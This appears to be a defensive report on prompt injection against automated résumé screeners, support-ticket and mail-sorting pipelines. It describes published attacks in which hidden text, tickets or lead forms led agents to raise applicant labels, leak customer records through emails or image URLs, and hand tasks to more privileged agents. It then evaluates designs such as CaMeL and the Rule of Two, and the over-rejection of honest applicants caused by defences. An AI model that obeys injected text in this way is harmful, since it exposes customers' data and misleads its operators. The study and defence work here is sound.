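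A permission check can't stop a model from accepting a false claim. The second test used claims that seemed to have several independent sources. A malware analyst often uses more than one tool, and a single sentence in a file can turn up in the output of each. A rule that counted every appearance as separate support accepted 23 of 40 false claims. A rule that first grouped the findings by origin accepted none, and kept all 40 claims that had real support. In another test, which used output from three widely used analysis tools, the first rule accepted all 32 false claims and the second accepted none.

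The programs in these tests were artificial, and the second rule needs a reliable record of where each finding came from. A company that sorts email may not have such a record for what a customer writes, but the principle still applies. An invoice number that appears in an email's subject, body and attachment has one source, the sender, and only the company's own accounts can confirm it.

### Invented careers

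Applicants sometimes list false jobs on their résumés, and an interviewer who sees one can ask about it. If an applicant hides the false job in text that people can't see, only the screening model takes it into account, and the applicant never has to defend it.

In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how well such text works. They paired real LinkedIn profiles with job advertisements and tested 150 of the pairs. Models labelled each applicant a strong match, a potential match or no match. The researchers then added one of four kinds of text in one of four places, and counted an attack as successful if the applicant's label improved.

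The table shows the attack success rate without any defence. The last column is the average over all twelve model settings in the study.

| Added text | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini, long reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to rate the applicant highly | 8.1% | 12.6% | 20.6% | 82.6% | 32% |
| Hidden keywords from the advertisement | 8.3% | 6.6% | 9.1% | 82.4% | 24% |
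| Invented work experience | 19.2% | 40.0% | 16.6% | 99.6% | 41% |
| Claim that the employer had relaxed the requirements | 50.8% | 97.5% | 38.1% | 99.5% | 67% |

Invented experience worked better than an order in ten of the twelve settings. The claim about relaxed requirements usually worked best. The company could verify that claim against its own records, as with the invented compliance check in the advertisement.

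However, this comparison of orders and false evidence is imperfect. The text about relaxed requirements also told the model which label to choose, and the invented experience came with a statement that the applicant was a perfect match. Those additions may explain some of the success.

GPT-5's results are also odd, because even keywords that most other models ignored raised the label in 82% of cases. Mu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's safety training may be responsible, since it focuses on whether an answer is harmful, and a favourable job rating isn't harmful. A lack of reasoning seems a more likely cause, because attacks on GPT-5 mini succeeded about 95% of the time with minimal reasoning and about 20% of the time when it reasoned at length. All of these models have since had successors, so the differences between kinds of text are more informative than the rates.

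A label improved by an attack isn't necessarily wrong, because judgements about applicants vary so much. Three people with hiring experience agreed on whether to accept or reject only 25 of 61 applicants. A better label is more clearly wrong for the 19 whom all three rejected. The models accepted 5.3% of this small sample as at least a potential match without an attack and 42.2% with one.

### Honest applicants rejected by the defences

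Mu and colleagues tested two defences. The first added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to reject anyone who tried to cheat. The second trained the model further on 10,000 general examples with an unrelated instruction inserted into the text, to teach it to recognise and report such instructions. They appear to have used a small Qwen model, because the acceptance rate for honest applicants matches that model's.

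| | No defence | Prompt rule | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful orders | 30.6% | 18.8% | 16.0% | 9.1% |
| Successful keywords | 16.3% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 6.6% |
| Successful invented experience | 41.1% | 21.0% | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Successful claims of relaxed requirements | 80.9% | 80.7% | 54.6% | 41.1% |
| Honest applicants accepted | 46.2% | 33.7% | 35.9% | 26.8% |

The prompt rule did almost nothing against the strongest attack but made the model reject many more applicants who had hidden nothing. The paper reports that the additional rejections amounted to 12.5% of all honest applicants with the prompt rule, 10.4% with the training and 19.4% with both. As a share of the honest applicants whom the model would otherwise have accepted, the losses are 27%, 22% and 42%. Some of these people may have been unsuitable, but nothing in the study suggests that the defences singled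 out the unsuitable ones.

Whether these defences are worth using depends on how many applicants cheat. Suppose 1,000 people apply and ten hide text in their résumés, roughly the 1% that Search Engine Journal reported for one large collection. If the four kinds of hidden text are equally common, the prompt rule stops about one successful attack and rejects 124 more honest applicants. The two defences together stop two or three attacks and reject 192 more honest applicants. Either option makes sense only if the employer considers accepting someone because of hidden text many times worse than wrongly rejecting an honest applicant.

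An applicant who passes the screening usually meets a person next, who may notice that the claimed experience is missing. Nobody meets the applicants who are screened out, so a wrongful rejection is more likely to go unnoticed.

In hiring, wrong rejections stay hidden and wrong approvals come to light in interviews. The reverse is true in advertising, where wrong rejections lead to complaints. Most job applicants expect to be rejected, many never learn the reason, and they can't compare their treatment with anyone else's. A legal right to an explanation helps only those who suspect that something went wrong. If nobody at the company reads the rejections, its only evidence about the defence comes from interviews. It will see fewer unqualified people there, conclude that the defence works, and perhaps make the rule stricter.

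The overall acceptance rate doesn't show the problem either, because there is no agreed rate to compare it with. Without any attack or defence, a DeepSeek model accepted 80.3% of the same 463 pairs of applicants and jobs, the Qwen model 46.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 19.9%. A company that introduced a defence and a new model at the same time couldn't tell which had caused a drop in the rate.

An employer can check in advance for errors the defence introduces by running old applications through the pipeline with and without it and having someone read those whose label changed. With the prompt rule, that person would read roughly 125 of every 1,000 applications. The employer can also send suspected cheats to a person instead of rejecting them. The trained model seems to require this anyway. In the paper's example, its output reports the foreign instruction and includes a question to the user about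 how to proceed, but an unattended pipeline has no user to answer.

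## Support tickets: customer messages that reach company records

A pipeline that handles support requests usually needs access to the company's records, unlike a résumé screener, which needs little more than the résumé and the job advertisement. The support pipeline can't answer a question about a late delivery, for example, without looking up the order. Injected text in one customer's message can therefore put other customers' data at risk.

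### From a wrong priority to other people's data

A run normally starts when a customer sends an email, fills in a form or writes in a chat window. The model works out what the customer wants and how urgent it is. It then looks up their details and either passes the request to the right employee or answers it. Mitchell (2025) notes in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* that Microsoft has published many examples of agents that do this work with no person involved.

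The invented mail sorter could only choose a label. Each further power gives a hijacked run something more to do.

| Power | What a hijacked run can do with it |
|---|---|
| Choose a category or priority | Send the ticket to the wrong queue, or move it ahead of others |
| Look up customer records | Bring other customers' data into the prompt |
| Write to the customer | Send the attacker whatever the model has read |
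| Change records | Alter a price, a contact address or another ticket |
| Call on other agents | Use powers that the first agent lacks |

Some of these powers do little harm alone. A model that can read every record but can output only a ticket's priority has almost no way to pass the records on, and a model that can write to customers but sees only the current message has little confidential information to send. Disclosure requires both access to records and a way to send them out, which a support system has if it looks up records and replies to customers.

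The risk also depends on how records are chosen for the model. If an ordinary program finds the sender's account and puts only that account in the prompt, a hijacked run can't disclose anyone else's data. Letting the model write its own database queries works better when customers have forgotten their order number or write from a new address, but injected text can then influence those queries.

An agent that can change records can cost a company money without disclosing any data. In December 2025 the security company Tenable showed this with a test agent for booking trips, built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents. Tenable's researchers asked the agent in the chat to change a price from $1,000 to $0, and it did. This was direct injection, but an attacker could try to trigger the same kind of change with text injected through an email.

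### One email to a customer service agent

The clearest demonstration on a support desk comes from the security company Zenity. *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a simplified copy of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio and Microsoft had showcased on YouTube. The agent ran whenever an email arrived in its inbox. It looked up missing customer details and forwarded each request to the appropriate employee. In Zenity's copy, the details came from Salesforce, a widely used customer database.

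The researchers first sent emails that made the agent reveal the names of its reference files and tools. In a second attack, they used one of those names to request a file listing which employee looked after which customer account, and within seconds the agent emailed back the whole file, about ten rows. In a third, they told the agent to fetch customer records with its Salesforce tool and send them to an outside address, and it sent dozens of complete records. No employee clicked on or approved anything during the attacks.

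The agent's replies carried the data out. The first replies also gave the researchers running the attack the names of the file and the tool, which they would otherwise have had to guess. A stranger writing to the mail sorter would get no such feedback.

The agent sent only as many records as fitted into one email, though Zenity describes the result as the theft of the entire customer database. An attacker could presumably ask for more. At 50 records per email, a database of 20,000 customers would take 400 emails, less than 1% of what the invented company receives in a day. But repeated requests would work only if the tool lets the model fetch the next batch each time, and Zenity doesn't report trying this.

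Zenity tested a copy of the agent that it had built itself, choosing the tools and filling the reference file, so the test shows that the design was vulnerable, not that McKinsey lost any data. PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio* accordingly lists the case as an exercise. The reviewer in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), who is habitually suspicious of overhyped security research, still found the report sobering. According to SecurityWeek, researchers found more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that engage with the internet, but it is unclear from that figure how many of them combine an open inbox with access to customer data.

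### What Microsoft fixed

Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 13 March, issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity $8,000. Zenity found that its attack texts no longer worked.

Microsoft didn't explain the fix in its reply. Zenity concluded from its own tests that the fix is mainly a classifier that recognises injected text and keeps it from the agent. If so, the design that made the attack possible is unchanged, because a stranger's email can still start a run with the same tools.

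Zenity says injection is still possible with different wording. It doesn't report a new text that got through, so for this agent the claim is a prediction. The prediction is plausible because most teams in the LLMail-Inject contest got past Microsoft's text classifier even on the hardest level.

Zenity also advises companies to list the exact email addresses that can trigger an agent. This suits an agent that serves a single department, but a customer service inbox is meant to receive mail from people the company doesn't know yet.

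Seven months after the fix, another security company, Capsule, reported a second way to make a Copilot Studio agent leak data. The text entered through a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) explains that the form's input could trigger the agent's connected actions and send customer data to an attacker's email address. The vulnerability record in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) shows that an attacker needed neither an account nor any action by a user.

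Microsoft patched that flaw on 15 January 2026. Claw Times, a minor site retelling a VentureBeat article, claims that the patch did not fully stop data from leaving, but this is thin evidence. The site also calls the patch four months old, although Capsule published its findings in April, three months after the patch.

### Text that waits for an employee

Zenity's agent read each email as soon as it arrived. Injected text can also sit in a database until someone's ordinary request brings it into a prompt. The security company Noma demonstrated this in 2025 on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. Many companies that use it have a contact form on their website, and the Web-to-Lead feature turns each completed form into a "lead", the record of a potential buyer.

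*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reproduces Noma's own account. Most of the form's fields take at most 80 characters, but the description field takes 42,000, which is ample room for instructions. Noma's researchers put instructions in that field and submitted the form. The text had no effect until someone in the role of an employee asked Agentforce to look at the lead, answer the person's questions and draft an email with the results. The agent then followed both the employee's request and the stored instructions. It collected the email addresses of other leads and placed them inside the web address of an image in its answer. Loading the image sent the email addresses to the researchers' server.

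The employee asked the agent to answer the lead's questions, which made the attack easier because Noma had written most of the injected text as questions. The agent could follow much of that text while doing what the employee asked. The researchers had worded the request to allow this. Sales staff might well write something similar, but a request to count this week's leads might not have had the same effect.

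An employee was present throughout, so this was not strictly an unattended pipeline. Their presence made little difference, though, because displaying the answer sent the data before the employee could notice anything odd in it.

Agentforce loads images only from an approved list of domains. One domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. Salesforce later recovered the domain, and on 8 September 2025 it began to block agents from sending output to web addresses outside a list of trusted ones. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the company's description of this as a control for the time "after a successful prompt injection", so it isn't meant to prevent the injection itself. The approach is sound because a list of addresses works without having to recognise an attacker's wording.

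This defense depends on finding every route by which data can leave. In April 2026, Capsule published another attack on Agentforce that began with a public lead form, this time sending the data out by email. Claw Times reports that Salesforce fixed "the specific scenario described" and now requires human confirmation by default when an agent sends email. In September, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported a set of weaknesses called SalesBleed, in which data left through DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Researchers had thus published three different routes out of the same platform within about a year.

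The delay between the form and the leak causes two further problems. If a detector checks forms only on arrival, later improvements to it won't protect against text already stored unless the company scans its existing records again. This is presumably why the advice after Noma's disclosure included searching stored leads for unusual instructions. The agent's powers can also change during the delay. Text that could do nothing in March, when the agent only wrote summaries, may work in October because the company has connected the agent to email.

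A delay also hurts the attacker, who can't control whether anyone will ever ask about the record. If employees consult the agent about one lead in ten, a single stored text has a 10% chance of reaching the model. But the attacker can submit forms for free, and with thirty of them, the chance that at least one reaches the model is 96%.

Stored text can also move from one system to another. SecurityWeek reports that Zenity found hundreds of email systems that automatically open tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work. Some developers connect Jira to Cursor, a coding assistant, so a stranger's email can become a ticket that a coding agent reads. Zenity showed that such tickets could make the agent collect login credentials and send them out.

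### An administrator's permissions

Noma's attacker had no account, and the agent used access that the attacker lacked. In 2025, Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, ran a test on ServiceNow, whose software runs help desks inside many companies. His test shows more precisely how an attacker can use an agent's permissions.

Costello created a user who could open tickets but could not read anyone else's. As this user, he filed a ticket with instructions in its description. Later an administrator had an agent process the ticket. This agent categorised incidents and could read and summarise them, but Costello had asked for more than that in his instructions and suggested finding another agent if necessary. ServiceNow's software found one that could read, create and update records. Together, the agents copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the one Costello had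 filed, where his user could read them.

No access rule failed in the usual sense, because the low-ranking user never opened the confidential ticket. The agents opened it with the permissions of the administrator who had started them, rather than those of the person who had written the ticket with the injected instructions. The records that stored text can reach therefore depend on who triggers the agents to read it, so the same ticket could be harmless when a trainee processes it and expose confidential records when an administrator does.

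In other tests, Costello also made an agent give a malicious user the administrator role. Where the system could send email, he used it to send out the contents of records. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on the whole time.

Because the first agent passes tasks to a second, the first agent's own limits are a poor guide to the danger. A reviewer who looked only at the categorising agent would have found that it couldn't change a record and might reasonably have left it alone. The second agent received its task from inside the system rather than from a stranger, so a detector that inspects only incoming tickets wouldn't check that exchange.

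Three default settings made the hand-over possible. The available language models supported searching for other agents, agents published in the same place joined one team automatically, and each new agent was visible to the rest. The Hacker News (2025) wrote that these defaults help agents communicate but expose them to injection when an agent reads data that its user didn't enter. According to AppOmni, companies often don't realise that their agents form a team.

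ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. It updated its documentation and, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, emailed customers about the risk but left the feature on by default. There is a case for leaving it on, since cooperation between specialised agents is much of what ServiceNow sells, and Costello writes that the attack depended entirely on settings that customers control. The attack worked only because the tools could act without approval. Costello recommends requiring a person's approval for tools that change records or send email, and putting agents with different jobs in separate teams.

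Costello wants the feature off until a customer chooses it, and on this point he has the better argument. A setting protects only the companies that know about it, and the others are left with the default. AppOmni has a reason to stress the danger because it sells a product that monitors such agents, but ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour in its answer.

Costello told AdExchanger that the only real fix was to put a person in the loop, which he admitted would undercut the automation. In August 2025, Salesforce changed ten standard Agentforce actions to require human confirmation because of prompt injection, according to its *Security Advisories*. These include resetting a password and cancelling an order, as well as basic support tasks such as opening a case and adding a comment to one. Those steps no longer run unattended unless a company changes the settings back, which restores the original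 risk.

### A small test with text framed as tickets

The demonstrations at Zenity, Noma and AppOmni show that an attack can work, but none gives a success rate. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate for text that looks like a support ticket, though from a very small test.

In one test, Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, had the role of a customer service assistant that may discuss only its company's products. It received 60 texts with injected instructions, framed as support tickets, and followed the instructions in 44 of them (73%). In a set of 600 texts where the instructions were inside what looked like search results from a knowledge base, it followed them in 150 (25%).

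Wen and colleagues don't claim that a ticket is an especially good disguise, though these figures could suggest it. With 60 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61 to 83%. That is still well above 25%, so something about the smaller set worked better. But the two sets differed in more than the framing, and the test can't show which difference mattered. The 60 texts were a pilot for an experiment to find where in a model's network the decision to follow an injection occurs.

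There are several reasons not to apply the 73% to a leading commercial model. Qwen3-4B is much smaller, and it answered without reasoning first. Training also makes a large difference. On a set of direct attacks, a version of the same model not yet trained to follow instructions complied 65% of the time, and the finished version 28%. Large developers now train specifically against injection, and in published tests single attempts on the most resistant models rarely succeed.

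The test also measured a milder failure than those in the attacks on company records, because it counted an attack as successful if the model left its assigned role. No ticket received a wrong priority, and there were no customer records to steal. A model that gives an off-topic answer when attacked won't necessarily send out a customer list.

The result is more relevant to a company that uses a model of this size. A small model is a tempting choice for sorting tickets because the task looks easy and the model does it cheaply.

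### Misrouted tickets and real attacks

There is little evidence on injections that give a support ticket the wrong priority or send it to the wrong team, though these are the simplest decisions to hijack at a support desk. Zenity, Noma and AppOmni all targeted data or permissions. The closest measurements come from other tasks, such as labeling résumés, where hidden text improved the labels.

Researchers have less reason to study injections that give tickets the wrong priority than those that disclose information. Microsoft paid Zenity for reporting an information disclosure, but a similar reward for showing how to move a complaint up a queue seems unlikely. It is also unclear what would count as an attack, because ordinary customers exaggerate the urgency of their problems.

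This could still do real harm to other customers. Suppose a team can handle 40 urgent tickets a day and receives 40 genuine ones. If ten more people get routine complaints labelled "urgent", up to ten genuine emergencies wait until the next day. Each wrong label looks like a minor error, and the customers who wait don't know why.

An injection can succeed even if the agent categorizes the ticket correctly. Costello's injected text let the agent finish its original task after copying the confidential ticket, so someone who later checked only the assigned category might have found nothing wrong.

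Nobody appears to have publicly documented a criminal stealing customer data by sending injected text to a support desk. The record for Capsule's Copilot Studio flaw lists its status as "Not Exploited". Salesforce declined to tell The Register whether anyone had abused the flaw that Noma found, according to a copy of the article at updategamers (2025). However, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect injection.

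Researchers have successfully attacked live customer service systems, with the owners' permission. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, reports that Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti earned more than $50,000 in rewards for finding flaws that allow such attacks. Some chatbots offered to email the customer a transcript of the conversation. De Ceukelaire forged a sender's address and typed an instruction into the chat, which got a chatbot to write what amounted to a phishing email and send it to someone else from the company's own address. This was closer to direct injection, because he typed to the chatbot himself. But it shows that attackers can exploit even a limited ability to send email, and that a pipeline can't treat the address on a message as proof of the customer's identity.

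The lack of documented thefts is only mildly reassuring. The Cline incident came to light because the attacker published a package that anyone could inspect. A support agent that emails customer records to an attacker leaves no such public evidence, and in the company's outbox the email looks like any other reply to a support ticket.

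## Rebuilding a mail sorter so that injected text can do less

The support agents that Zenity and AppOmni tested were dangerous because the model that read strangers' messages could also open records and send what it found. A more resistant model would follow fewer injected instructions, but a company can also limit what happens when the model does follow one. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that the model may stay vulnerable. They argue that once it has read untrusted content, the system around it must make it impossible for that content to trigger a harmful action.

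The invented mail sorter started out fairly safe, since its model only picked one of three labels. Suppose the company has since extended it and, to save money, has the model read twenty messages at a time. The model also keeps notes on senders, writes a summary for the department that receives each message, looks up customer accounts and answers simple questions by email. These additions are useful, but they give injected text more ways to cause harm. The company can undo them one at a time.

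### One message per run

If a mail sorter puts twenty messages in one prompt, a fraudster's text in one of them can change the labels of the other nineteen. *Efficient but Vulnerable* (Yue and Yao, 2025) measured this effect with groups of five questions, one of which contained an instruction about all the answers. Across seven models, the average attack success rate ranged from 63 to 97%. Groups of ten were almost as vulnerable. The models are old, and newer ones are probably more resistant, but a sorter that reads one message per run doesn't depend on that resistance to protect the other messages.

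Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this design map-reduce. A separate run handles each document and returns a restricted answer, and a later step combines the answers. A malicious document can then distort only the answer from its own run.

Processing each message in its own run uses more tokens. If the instructions take 1,000 tokens and an average message takes 300, a group of twenty needs 350 input tokens per message, while a single run needs 1,300, nearly four times as many. The model also can't detect suspicious patterns across messages, such as twenty near-identical payment requests from different addresses that each look unremarkable alone. An ordinary program can count near-duplicates instead.

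### No memory between runs

If a mail sorter keeps notes between runs, text injected in one message can affect how it handles later ones. A fraudster could send a message on Monday that gets the sorter to note that his firm is an approved supplier, then send a payment request on Thursday. Monday's message contains no request, so a detector has little to find. Starting every run from the same instructions, with no notes, prevents Monday's message from affecting how the sorter handles Thursday's.

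The rebuilt sorter works less well for customers who write "it still doesn't work" and expect the company to know what "it" is. Ordinary code can restore some of the context by adding facts from the company's records, such as whether the address has an open complaint.

### Fixed labels and no free text

The summary is the riskiest thing the extended sorter writes, because it can carry an injected instruction to another model, much as one agent passed a task to the next in AppOmni's test.

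*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a model that reads untrusted text can pass on only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a preset list. None of these can hold a command. The researchers also cap the number of values, since a long enough list of numbers could encode text. In their online shopping agent, one model gives each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The model that makes the purchase sees the scores but not the review. Attack success fell to zero in this case study and two others, a calendar agent and a bug-fixing agent. The researchers exclude attacks that only mislead the model with false information, so a fake positive review can still receive a high score.

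The sorter can return a label and perhaps one or two other fields, such as whether the message mentions a bank account. Staff no longer get a summary, so they have to read the email. The sorter also has to choose from a fixed list of labels, even when a message fits two of them or none.

The program that checks the model's answer needs a safe way to handle any answer that isn't on the list. If it filed those answers under "routine", a fraudster who wanted that label would only have to confuse the model.

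### No tools in the run that reads the message

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model plans the work and uses the tools but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. The privileged model can pass on the quarantined model's answer by using a variable name, without seeing the answer itself.

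A mail sorter doesn't need the privileged model, because the steps are the same for every message. A programmer can hard-code them: fetch the message, get a label, move the message. Injected text made Zenity's test agent fetch customer records and email them out, but it can't make a model without tools do either.

The sorter can then no longer check an order before deciding whether a complaint is urgent, and it can't answer questions in its own words. Ordinary code can still send a standard reply the company has written for a given label.

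A sorter that outputs only a label can still leak a little information. A choice among three labels carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. If the prompt contained a 128-bit password, and the fraudster could see the label each message received, 81 messages could in principle be enough to extract it. The fraudster can send thousands, so secrets don't belong in the prompt.

### Ordinary code performs the action

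The program that moves the messages should have permission to do only that. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorized. The code therefore needs its own rules, for example that messages can go only to listed folders and that no label can start a payment. The code accepts one word from the model and ignores everything else.

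Somebody has to write and maintain these rules. Each new label now requires a change to the program, whereas with a free-form agent the company could add a new kind of handling by editing a sentence in the prompt.

### CaMeL: a new program for every request

An office assistant can't run on one fixed program, because different requests need different steps. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), has a model write a program for each request. It also fixes a weakness in the dual-model design.

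Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that weakness with the paper's example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model never processes the notes, so injected text there can't add a step to the plan. But the quarantined model has to find the address in them, and the injected text can make it return the attacker's address instead. The plan then runs as written and sends the document to the wrong person. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also concludes, from a formal analysis, that splitting the models stops injected tool calls but not injected content in a value that the plan uses.

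In CaMeL, the privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for it in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. Bob's address comes from the notes, which are untrusted, so the address counts as untrusted too. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a policy, which might allow email only to known addresses. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a follow-up project, explains that injected text can still alter the value of a variable, and that the policies exist to catch this. If an address is unknown, CaMeL can ask the user. An unattended pipeline has no user to ask, so it would have to hold the email or refuse to send it.

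In later tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks, but how much work it still got done varied from test to test. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026) both ran it on AgentDojo. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, ran it on 90 cases built for the study. The last two columns cover tasks without injected text.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | With CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | With CaMeL |
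|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | – | 0% | – | 29.9% |
| *Kairos* | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 17.0% | 1.3% | 95.3% | 13.3% |

SecureClaw and Kairos compete with CaMeL, so their developers had no particular reason to get the best results from it. The Amazon cases were probably hard for CaMeL because the agent often learns the correct amount or recipient only from what it reads during the task. In those cases, CaMeL reduced successful attacks by 92%, but it also reduced completed tasks by 86%. Some of that security may come from runs that never reached the decision under attack.

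*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to CaMeL. Ilia Shumailov worked on both the paper and CaMeL. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The drop therefore seems to shrink as models get better at planning. The researchers had to tell the planner in advance what each tool's output looks like, because the planner writes code for data it never sees.

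They also tested security on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 949 attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't make it immune to attackers who adapt.

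The attacks that still worked passed from one agent to another as free text. In a separate demonstration where every agent ran CaMeL, one agent read a database of job applicants, a coordinating agent had the data summarised, and another was to send the summary to a colleague. Text injected into the database ended up in the summary, which the sending agent received as part of its instructions, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The mail sorter's summaries would have created the same weakness. When the researchers passed instructions and data between agents through separate channels, none of the attacks in their benchmark succeeded.

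A sorter that returns only a label avoids most of CaMeL's drawbacks. Its program never changes, so no model has to plan without access to the data.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers designers a simpler test. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating with the outside. An agent that needs all three shouldn't operate without supervision, by which Meta means human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

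Meta's example is an assistant that reads incoming email, sees the whole inbox and sends messages. The designers can accept email only from trusted senders, remove the private data, or restrict sending to trusted recipients and drafts that a person has checked.

An unattended pipeline has no person to approve its actions, so without some other reliable check it must give up one of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive records, or the ability to act or send data out. A mail sorter has to accept mail from strangers, so it can either move messages without access to sensitive records or read those records without being able to act on them or send them anywhere. The rebuilt sorter is stricter, because the run that reads the message has neither records nor tools.

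Applying the rule requires knowing what a system can reach, which is hard to work out. Cline's triage job seemed to have little access to anything sensitive, but the shared cache connected it to the publishing tokens.

Meta concedes that the rule fits some uses poorly, including background processes where human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. It hopes oversight agents will eventually be able to give that approval instead. I would be cautious about that for a mail sorter, since an overseer that reads the same email could be manipulated by the same text.

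### A permitted label can still be wrong

None of these designs stops the fraudster from getting a message labeled "routine". If the attack success rate stays at 8%, the rebuilt sorter still makes 20 hijacked decisions a day, as many as the original. The redesign limits the harm each one can do, but the fraudulent payment request still reaches the accounts department.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this kind of attack branch steering. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Their planner decides in advance what to do in each situation, such as closing a cookie notice if one appears. An advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can then get the agent to click on it, because the plan already includes the click and the attacker only needs to supply false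 information about what is on the screen.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) distinguishes two guarantees. Control-flow integrity means that every action belongs to the approved plan. Data-flow integrity means that untrusted data can't influence which approved branch the agent takes or set the critical details of an action. A mail sorter can fully achieve control-flow integrity but not data-flow integrity, because its job is to choose a branch based on untrusted data.

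Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limit. In their design for résumé screening, a malicious résumé can still raise its own ranking, but they note that a particularly good-looking résumé could too. This is a fair point, since the design lets an attacker do little more than an applicant who lies. But injected text may be easier to write than a convincing lie, and it may work more often.

The Amazon cases show how poorly restrictions on tools handle this problem. In one, a buyer disputes an order. The platform's record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence gives the amount as $1,074.99. The agent is supposed to issue a refund, so a rule that permits refunds also permits one for the wrong amount. Progent, a defence that checks tool calls against generated policies, lowered the attack success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%. A program that removes suspicious text did much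 better against planted goals, which succeeded 2.4% of the time, but false statements about the current situation, a form of false evidence, still succeeded 12.1% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues define injection by its source's authority rather than its wording. Content is an attack if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. For example, someone who writes to a mail sorter can decide what to ask for, but not whether the company recognises him as a supplier.

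### Making a favourable label harder to exploit

One partial answer is to let the model raise suspicion but never lower it. Suppose ordinary code gives each message a suspicion level from 0 to 2 before the model reads it, and the model then gives its own. The sorter uses the higher of the two:

final level = max(level from code, level from model)

If the code assigns level 1 to any message with a bank account that isn't in the supplier records, a fraudster gains nothing by persuading the model to answer 0. But the model also can't correct the code's false alarms, such as a message from a real supplier that has changed banks. The rule protects only against what the code recognises. A message that leaves out the account number and asks the accounts department to phone the fraudster would still start at level 0.

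The company can also require independent evidence before a favourable label takes effect. For example, a payment request might reach the accounts department's ordinary queue only if the sender's address and account number match the company's own records. This works best when ordinary code compares them. ARGUS, another defence in the Amazon tests, allows an action only if the user's request or apparently normal content supports it. It reduced the attack success rate from 17.0% to 9.8%, but completed tasks fell from 95.3% to 78.9%. Injected text can still cause errors in how ARGUS classifies content as normal.

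A strict rule that labels need matching records would delay all mail from new customers and suppliers, who have no records yet. It makes more sense to apply the rule only to labels that could lead to serious losses.

Delaying risky actions can help too. New bank details might take effect after three days, while the code sends a notice to the address already on file. The notice matters as much as the delay, because if nobody checks a fraudulent change within those three days, the company still loses the money, only later. Delays don't help with messages labelled "urgent", because handling those late is itself harmful.

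### A label for suspected injection

If the sorter's model detects injected text and outputs "routine" followed by a warning, a strict program rejects the answer because it isn't on the list of allowed labels. A less strict program finds the word "routine" and discards the rest. Nobody reads the warning in either case, and in the second the message gets the label the fraudster wanted.

The company can fix this by adding a fourth label, "suspected injection". The program moves any message with this label to a quarantine queue that the other departments can't access, and a person decides what to do with it. This lets the model flag suspected injections, while the pipeline still handles almost all messages without human review.

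The label will catch planted instructions more often than false evidence. Zhang and colleagues examined how two models responded to planted text without a defence. In the cases where the models resisted, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly identified manipulation 43.4% of the time and GLM-5 18.0%. Both did so most often when the text tried to change their goal, and least often when it misstated the situation or the meaning of what they saw. Many attacks would therefore fail without being quarantined, and some would succeed without the model suspecting anything.

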